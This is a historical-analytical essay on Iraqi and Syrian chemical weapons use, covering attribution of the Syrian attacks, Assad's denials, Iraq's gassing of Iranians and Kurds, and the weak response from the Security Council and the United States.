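Syria began accusing its enemies of chemical attacks before Ghouta. In March 2013 it said rebels had gassed Khan al-Assal, a government-held village near Aleppo, and asked the UN to investigate. Partly because of that request, UN inspectors were in Damascus when sarin hit the city's Ghouta suburbs in August. In February 2014 the UN's commission of inquiry on Syria reported that the chemicals used in the two attacks had the same distinctive features, and that the Ghouta attackers probably had access to the army's stockpile. The commission did not establish who attacked Khan al-Assal, but its findings made the accusation against the rebels much less plausible.

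After sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, Assad called the attack a complete fabrication. Russia, his main foreign ally, said that Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel store of chemical weapons. These stories contradict each other, because gas from a rebel store would have left real victims, but Assad and Russia could create doubt without agreeing on a story.

Two international bodies had a mandate to say who was responsible. The UN and the OPCW ran the Joint Investigative Mechanism from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 CWC members voted to have the OPCW identify attackers itself, which led to the Investigation and Identification Team. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* summarises the Joint Investigative Mechanism's conclusions, and the OPCW's fifth report lists many of the cases.

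| Investigators | Attack | Agent | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | Talmenes, April 2014; Sarmin and Qmenas, March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | Marea, August 2015; Umm Hawsh, September 2016 | Mustard | Islamic State |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |
| OPCW team, 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian government |
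| OPCW team, 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| OPCW team, 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| OPCW team, 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Mustard | Islamic State |
| OPCW team, 2026 | Kafr Zita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian government |

The investigators attributed three attacks to Islamic State, which was fighting Assad. They would have been unlikely to do so if they were biased against him, as Syria and Russia claimed.

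Syria denied each finding against it. After the Saraqib report, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*, the foreign ministry denied using poison gas there or in any other Syrian town or village. According to the OPCW's fifth report, Syrian diplomats condemned any use of chemical weapons, by anyone and for any reason, in language close to the CWC's. They also argued that gas would have been militarily futile in an open valley like the one at Kafr Zita. That argument is fair if the aim was to destroy a military position, but weaker if the government was punishing a town.

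The OPCW team tested the claim that rebels had staged the Kafr Zita attack. It considered whether they had planted an empty cylinder and hired actors, or had released real gas and planted a cylinder to mislead investigators. The damage to the cylinder matched a fall from an aircraft, and the rebels had no aircraft. The munition was also of a previously undocumented type that government forces later used as standard. Anyone trying to frame the government would have copied a weapon it was already known to use.

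The flight records that Syria's new government gave the team show no helicopter leaving the Hama airbase at a time that fits the attack, which is a notable gap in the evidence. Experts told the team that the old air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its records. This is plausible, but it means the records can neither confirm nor refute the finding, which depends on the cylinder and the witnesses. The team also learned that the high command had delegated authority to use chlorine to commanders in the field. If so, the denials from Damascus concealed an official policy rather than the actions of rogue officers.

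Inspectors found more physical evidence in Syria in 2026, when the undeclared weapons they uncovered included aerial bombs of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that others must check its discoveries. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reports that the new government had handed over about 100,000 documents by October. The government has an obvious interest in blaming Assad, but it could hardly have invented a collection of that size, and investigators can compare the papers with the weapons.

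### The dispute over Douma

The most damaging dispute over evidence concerned Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, two chlorine cylinders hit residential buildings, and gas from one killed 43 people. Syria and Russia said that rescue workers had staged the scene on behalf of the United States. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to determine who was responsible, but in March 2019 it found reasonable grounds to believe that chlorine had been used as a weapon.

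Two months later a website published an assessment by an OPCW inspector, who thought it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand. A second inspector also challenged the mission's conclusions, and WikiLeaks published internal emails and documents. In a Russian account that the United Nations (2020) circulated, diplomats alleged that the OPCW had suppressed information and let almost none of the experts who had visited Douma help draft the report.

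The OPCW responded with an inquiry into the leaks. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that the first inspector had played only a minor supporting role and had not seen all the evidence. The second had never left the command post in Damascus. He had agreed in writing to an interim report and left the organisation before the mission did most of its analysis. These findings weaken the inspectors' authority but don't show that they were wrong about the cylinders. The inquiry concerned breaches of confidentiality, the organisation was investigating its own critics, and neither man cooperated.

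The OPCW's secrecy also made the leaks more persuasive. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* explains that the OPCW had asked the public to trust three unnamed groups of experts because they were well qualified and had reached the same conclusion separately. Readers who couldn't see the internal debate had no easy way to tell ordinary disagreement from a cover-up.

The later investigation gave a better answer to the two inspectors. OPCW (2023) drew on 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples, computer models and trials in which experts dropped cylinders. The team concluded that at least one government helicopter had dropped both of the original cylinders. It also investigated the alternative explanations that Syria and other governments suggested, but found no concrete evidence for them. Syria had refused the team access to the sites, and in 2021 told the OPCW that an Israeli air strike had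 destroyed the two cylinders.

The case for staging had also relied on medical staff from Douma, who said in 2018 that there had been no chemical attack. After Assad fell, two doctors and a nurse withdrew those statements in interviews for *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony* (Abou Rahal, 2024). One doctor said his interrogator kept a gun on the table, pointing at him. Officials made them carry recorders into their interviews with OPCW inspectors, then flew them to The Hague to repeat the story. They had blamed the choking on dust and smoke, which is an easy claim to make when the agent is chlorine. By 2024 they had reasons to distance themselves from the old government, but their accounts agree with each other and with the physical evidence. Survivors were also silenced. *Syrians can finally tell their stories about Assad's chemical attacks* (Michigan Public,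 2024) describes a man who lost his wife and four children and had to deny for six years how they died.

### Did denial protect the norm or hollow it out?

Lawyers have a good argument that denial can support a rule. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule if it breaks it but defends itself by appealing to exceptions. Aziz did this when he said Iran had used gas first. Assad's government went further and claimed to have followed the rule completely.

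Trying to hide its attacks also limited what Syria could do. If it used chlorine partly to avoid attention, the norm probably saved many lives, because the same number of sarin attacks would have killed far more people. The choice of chlorine is the best evidence that the norm still had some force, since it concerns what the government did as well as what it said. It shows that Assad knew others held the norm, but not that he held it himself.

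The opposing argument is that denial let the norm decay while governments professed to respect it. A denial doesn't have to convince anyone if other governments would rather not act. They can call for more evidence, appeal to both sides or question the investigators, and still say that they oppose chemical weapons. The American claim about Halabja had this effect, whatever the officials who made it intended, and so did Russia's attacks on the OPCW. Each unpunished attack gives the ruler more reason to think that the next one will go unpunished too.

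Iraq and Syria both continued chemical attacks after investigators had named them, which suggests that doubt about responsibility was not what protected them. UN specialists named Iraq in 1986, and Iraq went on to use gas at Sardasht and Halabja. The joint UN-OPCW body first blamed Syria for chlorine attacks in August 2016, and Syria attacked Kafr Zita that October and used sarin the following spring. Both governments still kept denying responsibility, so they must have thought that an open admission would harm them. The norm seems to have had more influence on what they admitted, and on which chemical Syria chose, than on whether they used gas at all.

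In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2016), the political scientist Michelle Bentley argues that governments used the taboo to advance their own interests, and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. She focuses mainly on American policy, which concentrated on chemical weapons while other weapons were killing far more Syrians. A government that draws a red line at gas can imply that it will tolerate bombs and starvation, and a ruler can win credit for giving up one weapon while continuing to kill with others.

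Bentley's claim that the taboo is used strategically fits the record well. Iraq and Syria also exploited it whenever they accused an enemy of breaking it. But such accusations are only worth making if the audience objects to gas, so they are also evidence that people outside the two regimes still held the taboo. It is harder to establish that the taboo made the Syrian war worse, because foreign governments had shown little willingness to stop the bombing before Ghouta and might have done even less without it.

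## How use continued after the danger had passed

Iraq and Syria both kept using gas once they were safe, which suggests that desperation was not their only reason. Iraq used most of its chemical weapons towards the end of its war with Iran. Wilson Center's *Part I* lists what Iraq later declared to UN inspectors for 1983 to 1988: 1,800 tons of mustard, 140 tons of tabun and 600 tons of sarin, in 19,500 bombs, 54,000 artillery shells and 27,000 rockets, or more than 100,000 munitions in total. The Special Advisor to the DCI (2004), who led the Iraq Survey Group for the US Director of Central Intelligence, reported that Iraq used almost two thirds of these munitions in the last 18 months of the war. That is about 3,600 a month, compared with roughly 800 a month from August 1983 to early 1987.

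Greater supply explains part of this increase. Iraq had been using its nerve agents as fast as it could make them, and its factories kept growing, so we can't tell from the totals alone whether Saddam's motives had changed. What his army was doing when it used gas is more useful evidence.

### From stopping assaults to planning attacks

Until 1987 Iraq used gas mainly to stop Iranian offensives. The highest toll came in early 1986, when Iran captured the al-Faw Peninsula and Iraq was probably in more danger than at any time since 1982. Iraqi mustard and tabun killed or injured 8,000 to 10,000 Iranians. This is what the desperation thesis predicts. In 1988, however, Iraq began using gas to support its own offensives, as selected attacks from the Survey Group's report show.

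| Date | Place | Iraqi army | Iranian dead and injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Hawizeh marshes | Defending | 3,000 |
| February 1986 | Al-Faw | Defending | 8,000 to 10,000 |
| April 1987 | Basra | Defending | 5,000 |
| April 1988 | Al-Faw | Attacking | Thousands |
| May 1988 | Fish Lake, near Basra | Attacking | Hundreds or thousands |
| June 1988 | Majnun Island | Attacking | Hundreds or thousands |
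| July 1988 | South-central border | Attacking | Hundreds or thousands |

According to an American intelligence paper in the GulfLINK (1990) archive, Iraq first used gas to prevent defeat and reduce its losses, and later made it part of combined operations to regain territory.

Iraq prepared its attack on al-Faw in advance and chose the date, so its use of gas there was not an emergency measure. The attack began on 17 April 1988, and Asadzade reports that Iraq retook the peninsula in 36 hours. The preparations had taken much longer. An officer reviewed them for Saddam at a meeting held as the battle ended, transcribed in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam Hussein and High-Ranking Officers Discussing the Liberation of Al-Fao* (1988). The army had trained about fifty formations and rehearsed on ground laid out like the battlefield. The high command had made a televised visit to the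 north so that Iran would expect the fighting there, and Saddam had delayed the attack by two days to complete the deception.

It's harder to say when Iraq's leaders stopped fearing defeat. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, American intelligence warned shortly before the sarin attacks of 1988 that Iraq's army would collapse if Basra fell. Iraq also expected another Iranian offensive at al-Faw that winter, but it never came. Western diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Iraqis Report Big Victory on Faw Peninsula* thought Iran probably lacked the troops. Saddam may therefore have gone into the battle at al-Faw believing that his enemy was stronger than it was. If so, fear could still have been part of the reason Iraq used gas there.

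Fear of defeat explains Iraq's use of gas much less well after April 1988. Iraq had won easily, yet it used gas in three more offensives over the next three months. On 28 April the CIA's warning officer predicted heavy use in two areas where Iraq was already moving its forces (Allen 1988, *Iraq -- Likely Increased Use of Chemical Warfare*). He did not suggest that Iraq was in trouble. He cited growing evidence that gas had contributed significantly to the victory, and wrote that the muted reaction abroad had reduced the political penalty for using more.

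Saddam still had a pressing reason to end the war quickly. Iran had refused every ceasefire since 1982, and he wanted to finish while he had the advantage. But many governments want to end a war quickly, even when they are winning, as the United States was when General Marshall proposed using gas in 1945. If that motive is enough, a regime may use gas without facing overthrow.

### An experiment on Iraq's own soldiers

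By 1988 gas had been a normal part of Iraqi military life for years. *Experimental chemical attack on June 27, 1985* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1985) is a file of army correspondence about an exercise in which Iraq exposed one of its own regiments to a poisonous agent. The soldiers had masks and had trained with them, but nobody told them the attack was an exercise. The army wanted to overcome the men's fear of gas that Iran might use against them, which it called the "psychological barrier". It assigned sixteen soldiers with degrees in psychology or social science to watch how the others reacted.

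Most of the men put on their masks within ten seconds. One hid under a blanket, another shouted that bombs were falling on him, and some slept through it. Others guessed the truth, because the anti-aircraft gunners had orders not to fire and the birds, dogs and cats seemed unharmed. A driver who was burying contaminated soil took off his mask to wipe away sweat, and his eyes and skin blistered. The medical team was so afraid of him that he had to undress himself. Three soldiers with asthma also had trouble breathing.

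The army's political department judged the experiment a success. The regiment had learned that gas was "a normal weapon" and that a mask was enough protection against it. The general staff began preparing a second experiment and noted that it would set a date once it had the president's permission.

The "psychological barrier" was fear of being gassed, and nothing in the correspondence suggests that anyone objected morally to gassing others. The exercise is better evidence of how routine the subject had become. Five departments exchanged memos about poisoning their own men, and their complaints were about faulty pumps and uncovered food. Brill points out in *A New Release from the Saddam Files* that some of the soldiers thought the wind had blown Iraqi gas back from the Iranian lines. General Hamdani had learned of the programme only in 1984, from friends. A year later, men in the trenches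 assumed their own side was using gas.

Brill also thinks the exercise had a practical purpose, since Iraqi gas often blew back. Troops used to wearing masks would later be useful in offensives, where they had to advance close behind their own chemical attacks.

### Gassing the Kurds

Iraq's attacks on Kurdish villages are stronger evidence against the second prediction than its attacks on Iranian troops are. Kurdish rebels had allied with Iran and were tying down soldiers that Iraq needed in the south, but they had no prospect of marching on Baghdad. Iraq began gassing their villages in April 1987.

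Saddam had given his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid control of the north. On a tape that Brill describes, Saddam mentioned that al-Majid had full authority to take military action there, so he did not need to keep contacting Baghdad. This removed one of the few points at which somebody might have stopped an attack. Saddam still made some of these decisions himself. An intelligence file from March to May 1987 concerns his own orders to use chemical weapons in the Balisan basin, a Kurdish area. Another file from 1987 contains plans for chemical strikes on mountain bases. The planners worried about running short of chemical weapons and about the diplomatic problem of striking close to the Turkish border.

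The attacks grew into the Anfal, a series of campaigns from February to September 1988 in which the army destroyed Kurdish villages and killed or deported their residents. According to JURIST's *Court tapes reveal Saddam discussed using chemical weapons to ‘exterminate thousands’*, Iraqi prosecutors later charged Saddam and six other officials over some 180,000 deaths. Most of these victims were shot, not gassed. The court heard recordings in which a voice identified as Saddam's said chemical weapons would "exterminate thousands", and al-Majid cursed any foreigners who might criticise him. Nobody in court made clear when or why the recordings were made.

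The gassing of the town of Halabja on 16 March 1988 was separate from the Anfal, which targeted villages. Iranian and Kurdish forces had just captured Halabja, partly to relieve a rebel headquarters that the first Anfal campaign was attacking. In the meeting about al-Faw, the officer briefing Saddam compared the loss of Halabja to that of al-Faw in 1986, so the army clearly took it seriously. But Saddam had decided to keep the Republican Guard, his best troops, in the south. He would hardly have done so if he had thought losing Halabja might bring down his government. The gas attack followed a serious local defeat, while the wider war was turning in Iraq's favour.

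It is still uncertain who ordered the attack. *Saddam Hussein's gassing of the Kurds* (Alvira, 2022) summarises research by David Palkki and Lawrence Rubin, who searched captured records, interrogation reports and memoirs and found no explicit order from Saddam. An FBI interrogator reported that Saddam, in captivity, had called the attack his own decision, but a CIA interrogator reported that he had flatly denied this. Tariq Aziz claimed that Saddam had not ordered the attack and had responded to it by withdrawing his generals' permission to use gas.

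Some evidence supports Aziz's story. Four days after Halabja, orders for the second Anfal campaign mentioned getting approval for "special" air strikes, which suggests that commanders could not order them on their own authority. If Saddam did impose a restriction, though, it made little difference. On 22 March the defence ministry ordered further strikes with "special munitions", meaning gas.

Palkki and Rubin conclude that Saddam was responsible whether or not he gave the order, because he had led his subordinates to understand that gassing Kurds was acceptable. He expressed no remorse about Halabja, and no officer involved faced demotion or discipline. He decorated men who had carried out the Anfal, and a memorandum in May 1988 dealt with cash rewards for eight officers who had planned and run its first two campaigns. At a meeting in 1989, al-Majid's circle recalled that one corps commander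 had been reluctant to carry out his orders, but the campaign went ahead anyway. A reluctant Iraqi general could at most delay things, whereas Admiral Leahy had been able to block Marshall's proposal in 1945.

These incentives help explain why the use of gas no longer depended on an emergency. Officers could expect a reward for using it and had reason to fear for their careers or their lives if they objected. Saddam also seems to have regarded the Kurds much as colonial governments had regarded the people they gassed. After the Anfal, he told his advisers that they had a responsibility to teach people who lived by the gun to work instead.

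The final Anfal campaign is the clearest test of whether danger to the regime was keeping the gas attacks going. Iran and Iraq stopped fighting on 20 August 1988. Saddam had survived the eight-year war, and neither Iran nor the Kurds could now overthrow him. Yet within days of the ceasefire, the Iraqi army attacked the remaining rebel areas near the Turkish border, again with gas.

A better explanation is that gas had become an easy way to empty rebel territory. In *Chemical Weapons, COIN, and Coercion* (2026), Palkki and a colleague treat the Anfal gassings as a problem of coercion and counterinsurgency (COIN). Rathmell argued in *Chemical Weapons in the Middle East* (1990) that the attacks of late 1988 had shown the value of gas against insurgents, because Kurdish guerrillas fled their territory for the first time in decades. The ceasefire had also freed much of Iraq's army to go north,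 so the guerrillas might have had to flee even if Iraq had not used gas. But Iraqi commanders could easily have credited the gas.

### Syria's attacks on the way to victory

Russia's air force joined the war on Assad's side in September 2015. Rebels still held large areas after that, but they no longer had much chance of taking Damascus. Schneider and Lütkefend nevertheless found new peaks in chemical attacks during the battle for Aleppo in 2016 and the campaign against Eastern Ghouta in 2018. The government was on the offensive both times and won.

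The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 is a less clear case. The government had retaken the rebel half of Aleppo four months earlier and was winning the war. But in March rebels had attacked towards Hama city, south of Khan Shaykhun, and the regime had used sarin against nearby Ltamenah twice that month. The regime faced a serious setback in one province, as Iraq had at Halabja. Neither regime's survival was at stake, yet both chose to use a nerve agent. At Khan Shaykhun, Syrian and Russian jets also bombed hospitals that had just taken in gas victims.

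Much of the chlorine campaign followed the elite Tiger Forces from one front to the next. The Tiger Forces had been among the first to use barrel bombs systematically, in 2013 and 2014. Their commander, Brigadier General Suheil al-Hassan, was an Air Force Intelligence officer, and more than 40 governments blamed him and his associates for coordinating the first chlorine attacks by helicopter. By July 2018 only 10 to 15 of the air force's 51 transport helicopters still worked, which made it easier for researchers to match their flights to troop movements on the ground.

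In September 2017 the Tiger Forces finished a campaign against Islamic State in central Syria and moved to northern Hama. By December, 61% of recorded flights by these helicopters began at a small new base nearby. On 4 February 2018 a helicopter from that base dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqeb. Nine days later the army announced that the Tiger Forces were going to Damascus, and from 18 February helicopters bombarded Eastern Ghouta with barrel bombs, a few of them filled with chlorine. Residents told GPPi that they had never seen bombardment on this scale.

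Whether a town suffered chlorine attacks from the air depended largely on which unit was fighting nearby, rather than on how badly the war was going, as we would expect if use was routine. Besides the Tiger Forces, government fighters around Damascus also used chlorine. They had been firing chlorine rockets regularly since at least January 2017, a year before the Tiger Forces arrived.

Gas was a tiny part of the assault on Eastern Ghouta, where rescue workers counted more than 23,000 projectiles and 19 chlorine attacks. By early April the rebels held only the town of Douma, where food and water were scarce and most people were living in crowded basements. The rebels knew they would lose and were holding out for better terms from Russian negotiators. The town surrendered the day after the chlorine attack of 7 April, and 21,145 fighters and civilians left for rebel territory in the north.

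The regime used gas even though it was days or weeks from victory. It had a plausible military reason, because it would have lost soldiers it could not easily replace if it had stormed a crowded town street by street. The shortage of soldiers began when Assad was fighting for survival, but it outlasted the threat to his rule, and gas remained useful while the shortage continued.

### Did gas work?

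A member of Douma's negotiating committee said that the attack put new pressure on the opposition to surrender, because people feared another one and no foreign government would prevent it. A fighter from a rebel group elsewhere in Eastern Ghouta told GPPi that gas had "settled the equation in favor of the regime". Both were well placed to know how people felt. But Douma had been under siege for years, and the towns around it had already surrendered under bombardment. Gas is unlikely to have decided who won, but it probably brought the surrender forward, perhaps by only a short time, and saved the regime some casualties.

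The question matters more for Iraq, because gas might have prevented its defeat. The Survey Group thought it had, at least for a time, by turning back Iranian mass assaults "when all other methods failed" and giving Iraqi forces time to regroup. Military analysts and diplomats in Baghdad reached a similar conclusion about the 1988 offensives. One of them, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Iraqis' Use of Poison Gas Stirs Fears of Proliferation*, called gas an important factor in Iraq's victories that year.

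Other analysts give most of the credit to factors other than gas. In a 1990 article in International Security, the American defence analyst Thomas McNaugher put more weight on Iraq's fortifications, its superior firepower and Iran's exhaustion. What was said at the meeting about al-Faw supports his view. The officer briefing Saddam counted about 1,400 guns, not including tanks. Saddam pointed out that the infantry had trained to wade through mud because Iran expected them to keep to the roads. The Iranian defenders were poorly organised, and some did not know whether to retreat or stay. The attackers left some of their weapons unused because of the wind. The speaker didn't name these weapons, but if they were chemical, Iraq won the battle with less gas than it had planned to use.

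In 1986 Iraqi gas killed or injured thousands of Iranians at al-Faw, but Iran still took the peninsula and held it for two years. In 1988 Iraq used gas there again and won in a day and a half. Gas alone can't explain the difference, since Iraq used it both times. By 1988 Iraq had a much better army and Iran had a weaker one. The comparison is imperfect because Iraq had also acquired more gas and added the deadlier sarin, but it suggests that gas was most effective when an army was already strong enough to take advantage of it.

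Gas may have had more influence on Iran's leaders than on the battlefield. In July 1988, Ayatollah Khomeini cited Iraq's extensive use of chemical weapons and Iran's inability to counter them as reasons for accepting a ceasefire. Hashemi Rafsanjani, the acting commander of Iran's forces, recalled that Halabja had frightened even the Revolutionary Guards. If Iraq struck Tabriz in the same way, he said, "there would be nothing we could do about it". Iraq had fired 164 long-range missiles at Tehran and other Iranian cities that year. None carried gas, but Saddam had warned Iran through Arab governments that he would use weapons Iranians had never considered, and many Iranians took this to mean gas attacks on their cities.

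Asadzade relies heavily on these statements when he argues that gas was decisive. They are good evidence that Iran's leaders feared gas. But Khomeini also wrote in his letter that his commanders thought a quick victory unlikely, and Asadzade himself lists a shortage of volunteers, economic trouble and the growing American naval presence in the Gulf. Leaders who had promised to fight until Saddam fell also had a reason to emphasise gas, since giving in to an outlawed weapon was less humiliating than admitting that the army was beaten. Gas probably helped Iraq to hold out in the middle of the war and made Iran readier to stop at the end, but Iraq's other advantages probably mattered more.

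*Regime Strategic Intent*, the section of the Iraq Survey Group's findings on Saddam's aims, reports that he believed chemical weapons had halted Iran's ground offensives and that weapons of mass destruction had saved his government more than once. He had used gas and survived, but he could not know how the war would have gone without it, and his officers were unlikely to tell him that he was wrong.

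A ruler's decision to use gas depends more on how much he believes it helps than on how much it actually does. Suppose gas raises a losing regime's chance of survival only from 30% to 31%. Under the formula for a threatened regime, a penalty of about 3% of V, the value of staying in power, would deter a ruler who knew this. A ruler who wrongly thinks gas raises the chance to 45% would use it despite any penalty up to a third of V. Saddam came out of the war with Iran convinced that the gain was large.

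Saddam Hussein also learned that success could quickly repair the damage to his reputation. In April 1988 The Christian Science Monitor reported that Iraq was looking much better than it had a month earlier, when it faced strong criticism over Halabja. The main change in that month was that Iraq had used gas to win at al-Faw.

Iraq stopped producing chemical agents when the war ended but continued its research. By the spring of 1990, Saddam had restarted production and was boasting of his chemical weapons in public. In March 1991 his forces used gas again, against an uprising in the south. Rathmell wrote that many developing countries with similar security problems had watched Iraq closely and decided that chemical weapons could be useful to them too. The American paper in the GulfLINK archive listed the lessons for the Middle East: gas could make up for a shortage of troops, the Geneva Protocol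 would not protect anyone from it, and the superpowers either could not or would not stop its use. A government that had learned those lessons would be harder to deter in its next crisis.

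## What outside governments did and what the users paid

Saddam Hussein believed that gas had saved his government, so he would have stopped using it only if he had expected a heavy penalty. The UN Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every state, could have imposed one, as could the United States, which was helping Iraq avoid defeat.

### How the Security Council dealt with Iraq

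The Council can pass resolutions, which may bind every state, or its president can issue a non-binding statement, which needs the agreement of all the members. It used both during the war.

| Date | Text | Did it name Iraq as the user? |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Statement condemning the use of chemical weapons | No |
| April 1985 | Statement condemning their use against Iranian soldiers | No |
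| February 1986 | Resolution 582, which deplored their use | No |
| March 1986 | Statement condemning their use by Iraqi forces | Yes |
| May 1987 | Statement on repeated Iraqi use and injuries to civilians | Yes |
| July 1987 | Resolution 598, which demanded a ceasefire and deplored their use | No |
| May 1988 | Resolution 612, which told both sides to stop | No |
| August 1988 | Resolution 620, which promised to consider measures against future users | No |

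The UN Security Council named Iraq only in non-binding texts. It adopted Resolution 620, the first to threaten consequences, on 26 August 1988, six days after the war with Iran had stopped and one day after Iraq had begun its last gas attacks on the Kurds. The secretary-general asked to send investigators, but Iraq refused, as did Turkey, where many survivors had fled, and the Council took no measures.

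Several permanent members of the Security Council wanted Iraq to survive. The Soviet Union and France were Iraq's main arms suppliers, and the United States feared an Iranian victory. The declassified files that Battle edited show how this affected the Council's statement of March 1984. American diplomats were told to seek a vote of "no decision" on an Iranian draft that condemned Iraq, and to abstain if they couldn't get one. On 29 March Nizar Hamdoon, Iraq's chief diplomat in Washington, told the State Department that Iraq would prefer a statement to a resolution. He wanted the text to recall earlier resolutions on the war, mention progress towards ending it, and name no country as the user of gas. The Council issued its statement the next day. According to a State Department memo, it contained "all three elements Hamdoon wanted".

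A UN official who had investigated Iran's complaint warned that Iran might make its own chemical weapons if nobody condemned Iraq. Iran did start a programme during the war, as it acknowledged after joining the CWC.

### What Washington knew and what it wanted

By November 1983 American officials knew that Iraq was using gas almost daily. They had decided to do little more than monitor the programme, because the United States was officially neutral, its intelligence sources were sensitive and a protest seemed unlikely to work. The State Department then argued that Washington had to respond in some way to keep its opposition to chemical warfare credible. On 26 November President Ronald Reagan signed a directive on the war that dealt with protecting oil supplies from the Gulf and did not mention chemical weapons.

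Reagan's envoy, Donald Rumsfeld, met Saddam in Baghdad on 20 December. According to detailed American notes, he said nothing to Saddam about gas. He did tell the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that it was one of several things that made it difficult for the United States to do more for Iraq.

The administration was firmer in March 1984, when it stopped an American company from shipping 22,000 pounds of a chemical weapons ingredient to Iraq and, two days later, publicly condemned Iraq's gas attacks. The statement also criticised Iran for trying to overthrow the Iraqi government. When reporters asked whether the finding that Iraq had used gas would affect American plans for more trade and full diplomatic relations, the State Department's spokesperson said no. In April Reagan ordered officials to condemn chemical warfare unambiguously and to develop plans "to avert an Iraqi collapse". The two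 governments restored relations on 26 November 1984.

Battle concludes that the administration saw chemical warfare as a possible embarrassment that complicated its efforts to help Iraq. The files support this, but they also suggest that Saddam's government cared about American opinion. A briefing for Rumsfeld's second visit described relations as "sharply set back" by the public condemnation. Losing American credit or intelligence might have troubled Saddam's government far more than this rebuke did.

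Washington had influence over Iraq only because Iraq needed its help to survive. But it was giving that help because it didn't want Iraq to fall, so Saddam would hardly have believed a threat to let Iran win.

American help became more direct as the gas attacks grew. The magazine Foreign Policy described this help in August 2013, drawing on declassified CIA files and an interview with Rick Francona, a retired air force officer who had worked with Iraq's military in Baghdad in 1988. Satellite images had shown Iran preparing for an offensive near Basra, and Reagan had written that "an Iranian victory is unacceptable". The Defense Intelligence Agency gave Iraq details of Iranian positions, which the Iraqis used in the offensives that began at al-Faw in April 1988. Francona said the Iraqis never told the Americans that they intended to use nerve gas, but "we already knew".

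Saddam could see that the United States still supported him after several years of gas attacks. This doesn't show that American officials wanted Iraq to use gas.

Congress came closest to imposing a serious penalty. In September 1988, after the last attacks on the Kurds, the Senate passed a bill that would have cut off American credit to Iraq and banned imports of its oil. The Reagan administration condemned the attacks but opposed the bill, which never became law. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush approved another $1 billion in credit guarantees so that Iraq could buy American farm products.

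### Suppliers and export controls

Foreign companies supplied much of what Iraq needed to make gas. West German firms provided equipment for the plants near Samarra, and traders in several countries sold the ingredients. The State Department wrote in November 1983 that Iraq had acquired its chemical weapons "with the essential assistance of foreign firms".

Governments began to restrict this trade after UN specialists confirmed in March 1984 that mustard and tabun had been used. That month the United States tightened its controls on exports of ingredients to Iran and Iraq. In June 1985 Australia initiated a meeting in Brussels where fifteen countries and the European Commission sought to make their export rules consistent, so that a buyer refused by one country could not go to another. They became known as the Australia Group, which still coordinates export controls.

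These controls came too late to stop Iraq. It already had working factories, could buy through middlemen, and began building plants to make the ingredients itself. It used most of its chemical munitions after 1986. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat kept selling it an ingredient of mustard gas until 1988, more than 1,000 tons in all. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and in 2007 an appeal court raised his sentence to 17 years.

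Earlier export controls might have achieved much more. A shortage of gas best explains why Iraq did not use it in the crisis of 1982, when it had only just begun to build its main plants. Unlike punishment, export controls work even on a ruler who doesn't expect to be around to face it. In the formula, they lower p1, the regime's chance of survival if it uses gas, because a small stock can do less to change the outcome of a war. They would have been much less useful against Syria, which had a large stockpile before its war began and could buy chlorine for ordinary purposes.

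### The Paris conference and the CWC

Governments did more to strengthen the law than to punish Iraq. In January 1989 representatives of 149 states met in Paris, condemned the use of chemical weapons and called for a treaty banning them altogether. Iraq took part in the conference, and the final declaration did not name it. Several Arab governments objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones.

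Diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a complete ban for years before they agreed on a text in 1992. When the CWC opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, 130 states signed it. It banned the stockpiling that the Geneva Protocol had allowed, so Iraq's attacks probably helped produce a stronger rule than the one Iraq had broken.

But the attacks were only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. The end of the Cold War made the largest stockpiles much less important to their owners, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of theirs. In the 1991 Gulf War, Western governments had to prepare their soldiers for Iraqi gas, which gave them a more direct interest in a ban. It is hard to say how quickly the negotiations would have ended without these events.

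The stronger norm did Saddam almost no harm. The severe penalties his government eventually faced were for invading Kuwait. Iraq did not join the CWC until 2009. It lost its chemical weapons because the Security Council ordered their destruction in April 1991, as a condition of the ceasefire after the invasion. The Council had also imposed economic sanctions because of the invasion, and these lasted more than twelve years.

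### Obama's red line and the deal of 2013

On 20 August 2012, four months before the first recorded gas attack in Syria, a reporter asked President Barack Obama about Assad's chemical weapons. Obama said his calculus would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which he called a red line. He did not say what he would do if Assad crossed it, and "a whole bunch" left it unclear whether a small attack would count.

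The American response to the first attacks was slow. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that Syria had probably used sarin on a small scale, but that it needed more evidence. In June it announced that the evidence was good enough, estimated that 100 to 150 people had died, and promised more military support for the rebels. By the time of the sarin attack on Ghouta in August, Assad had been using gas for eight months, and the United States had not attacked his forces directly.

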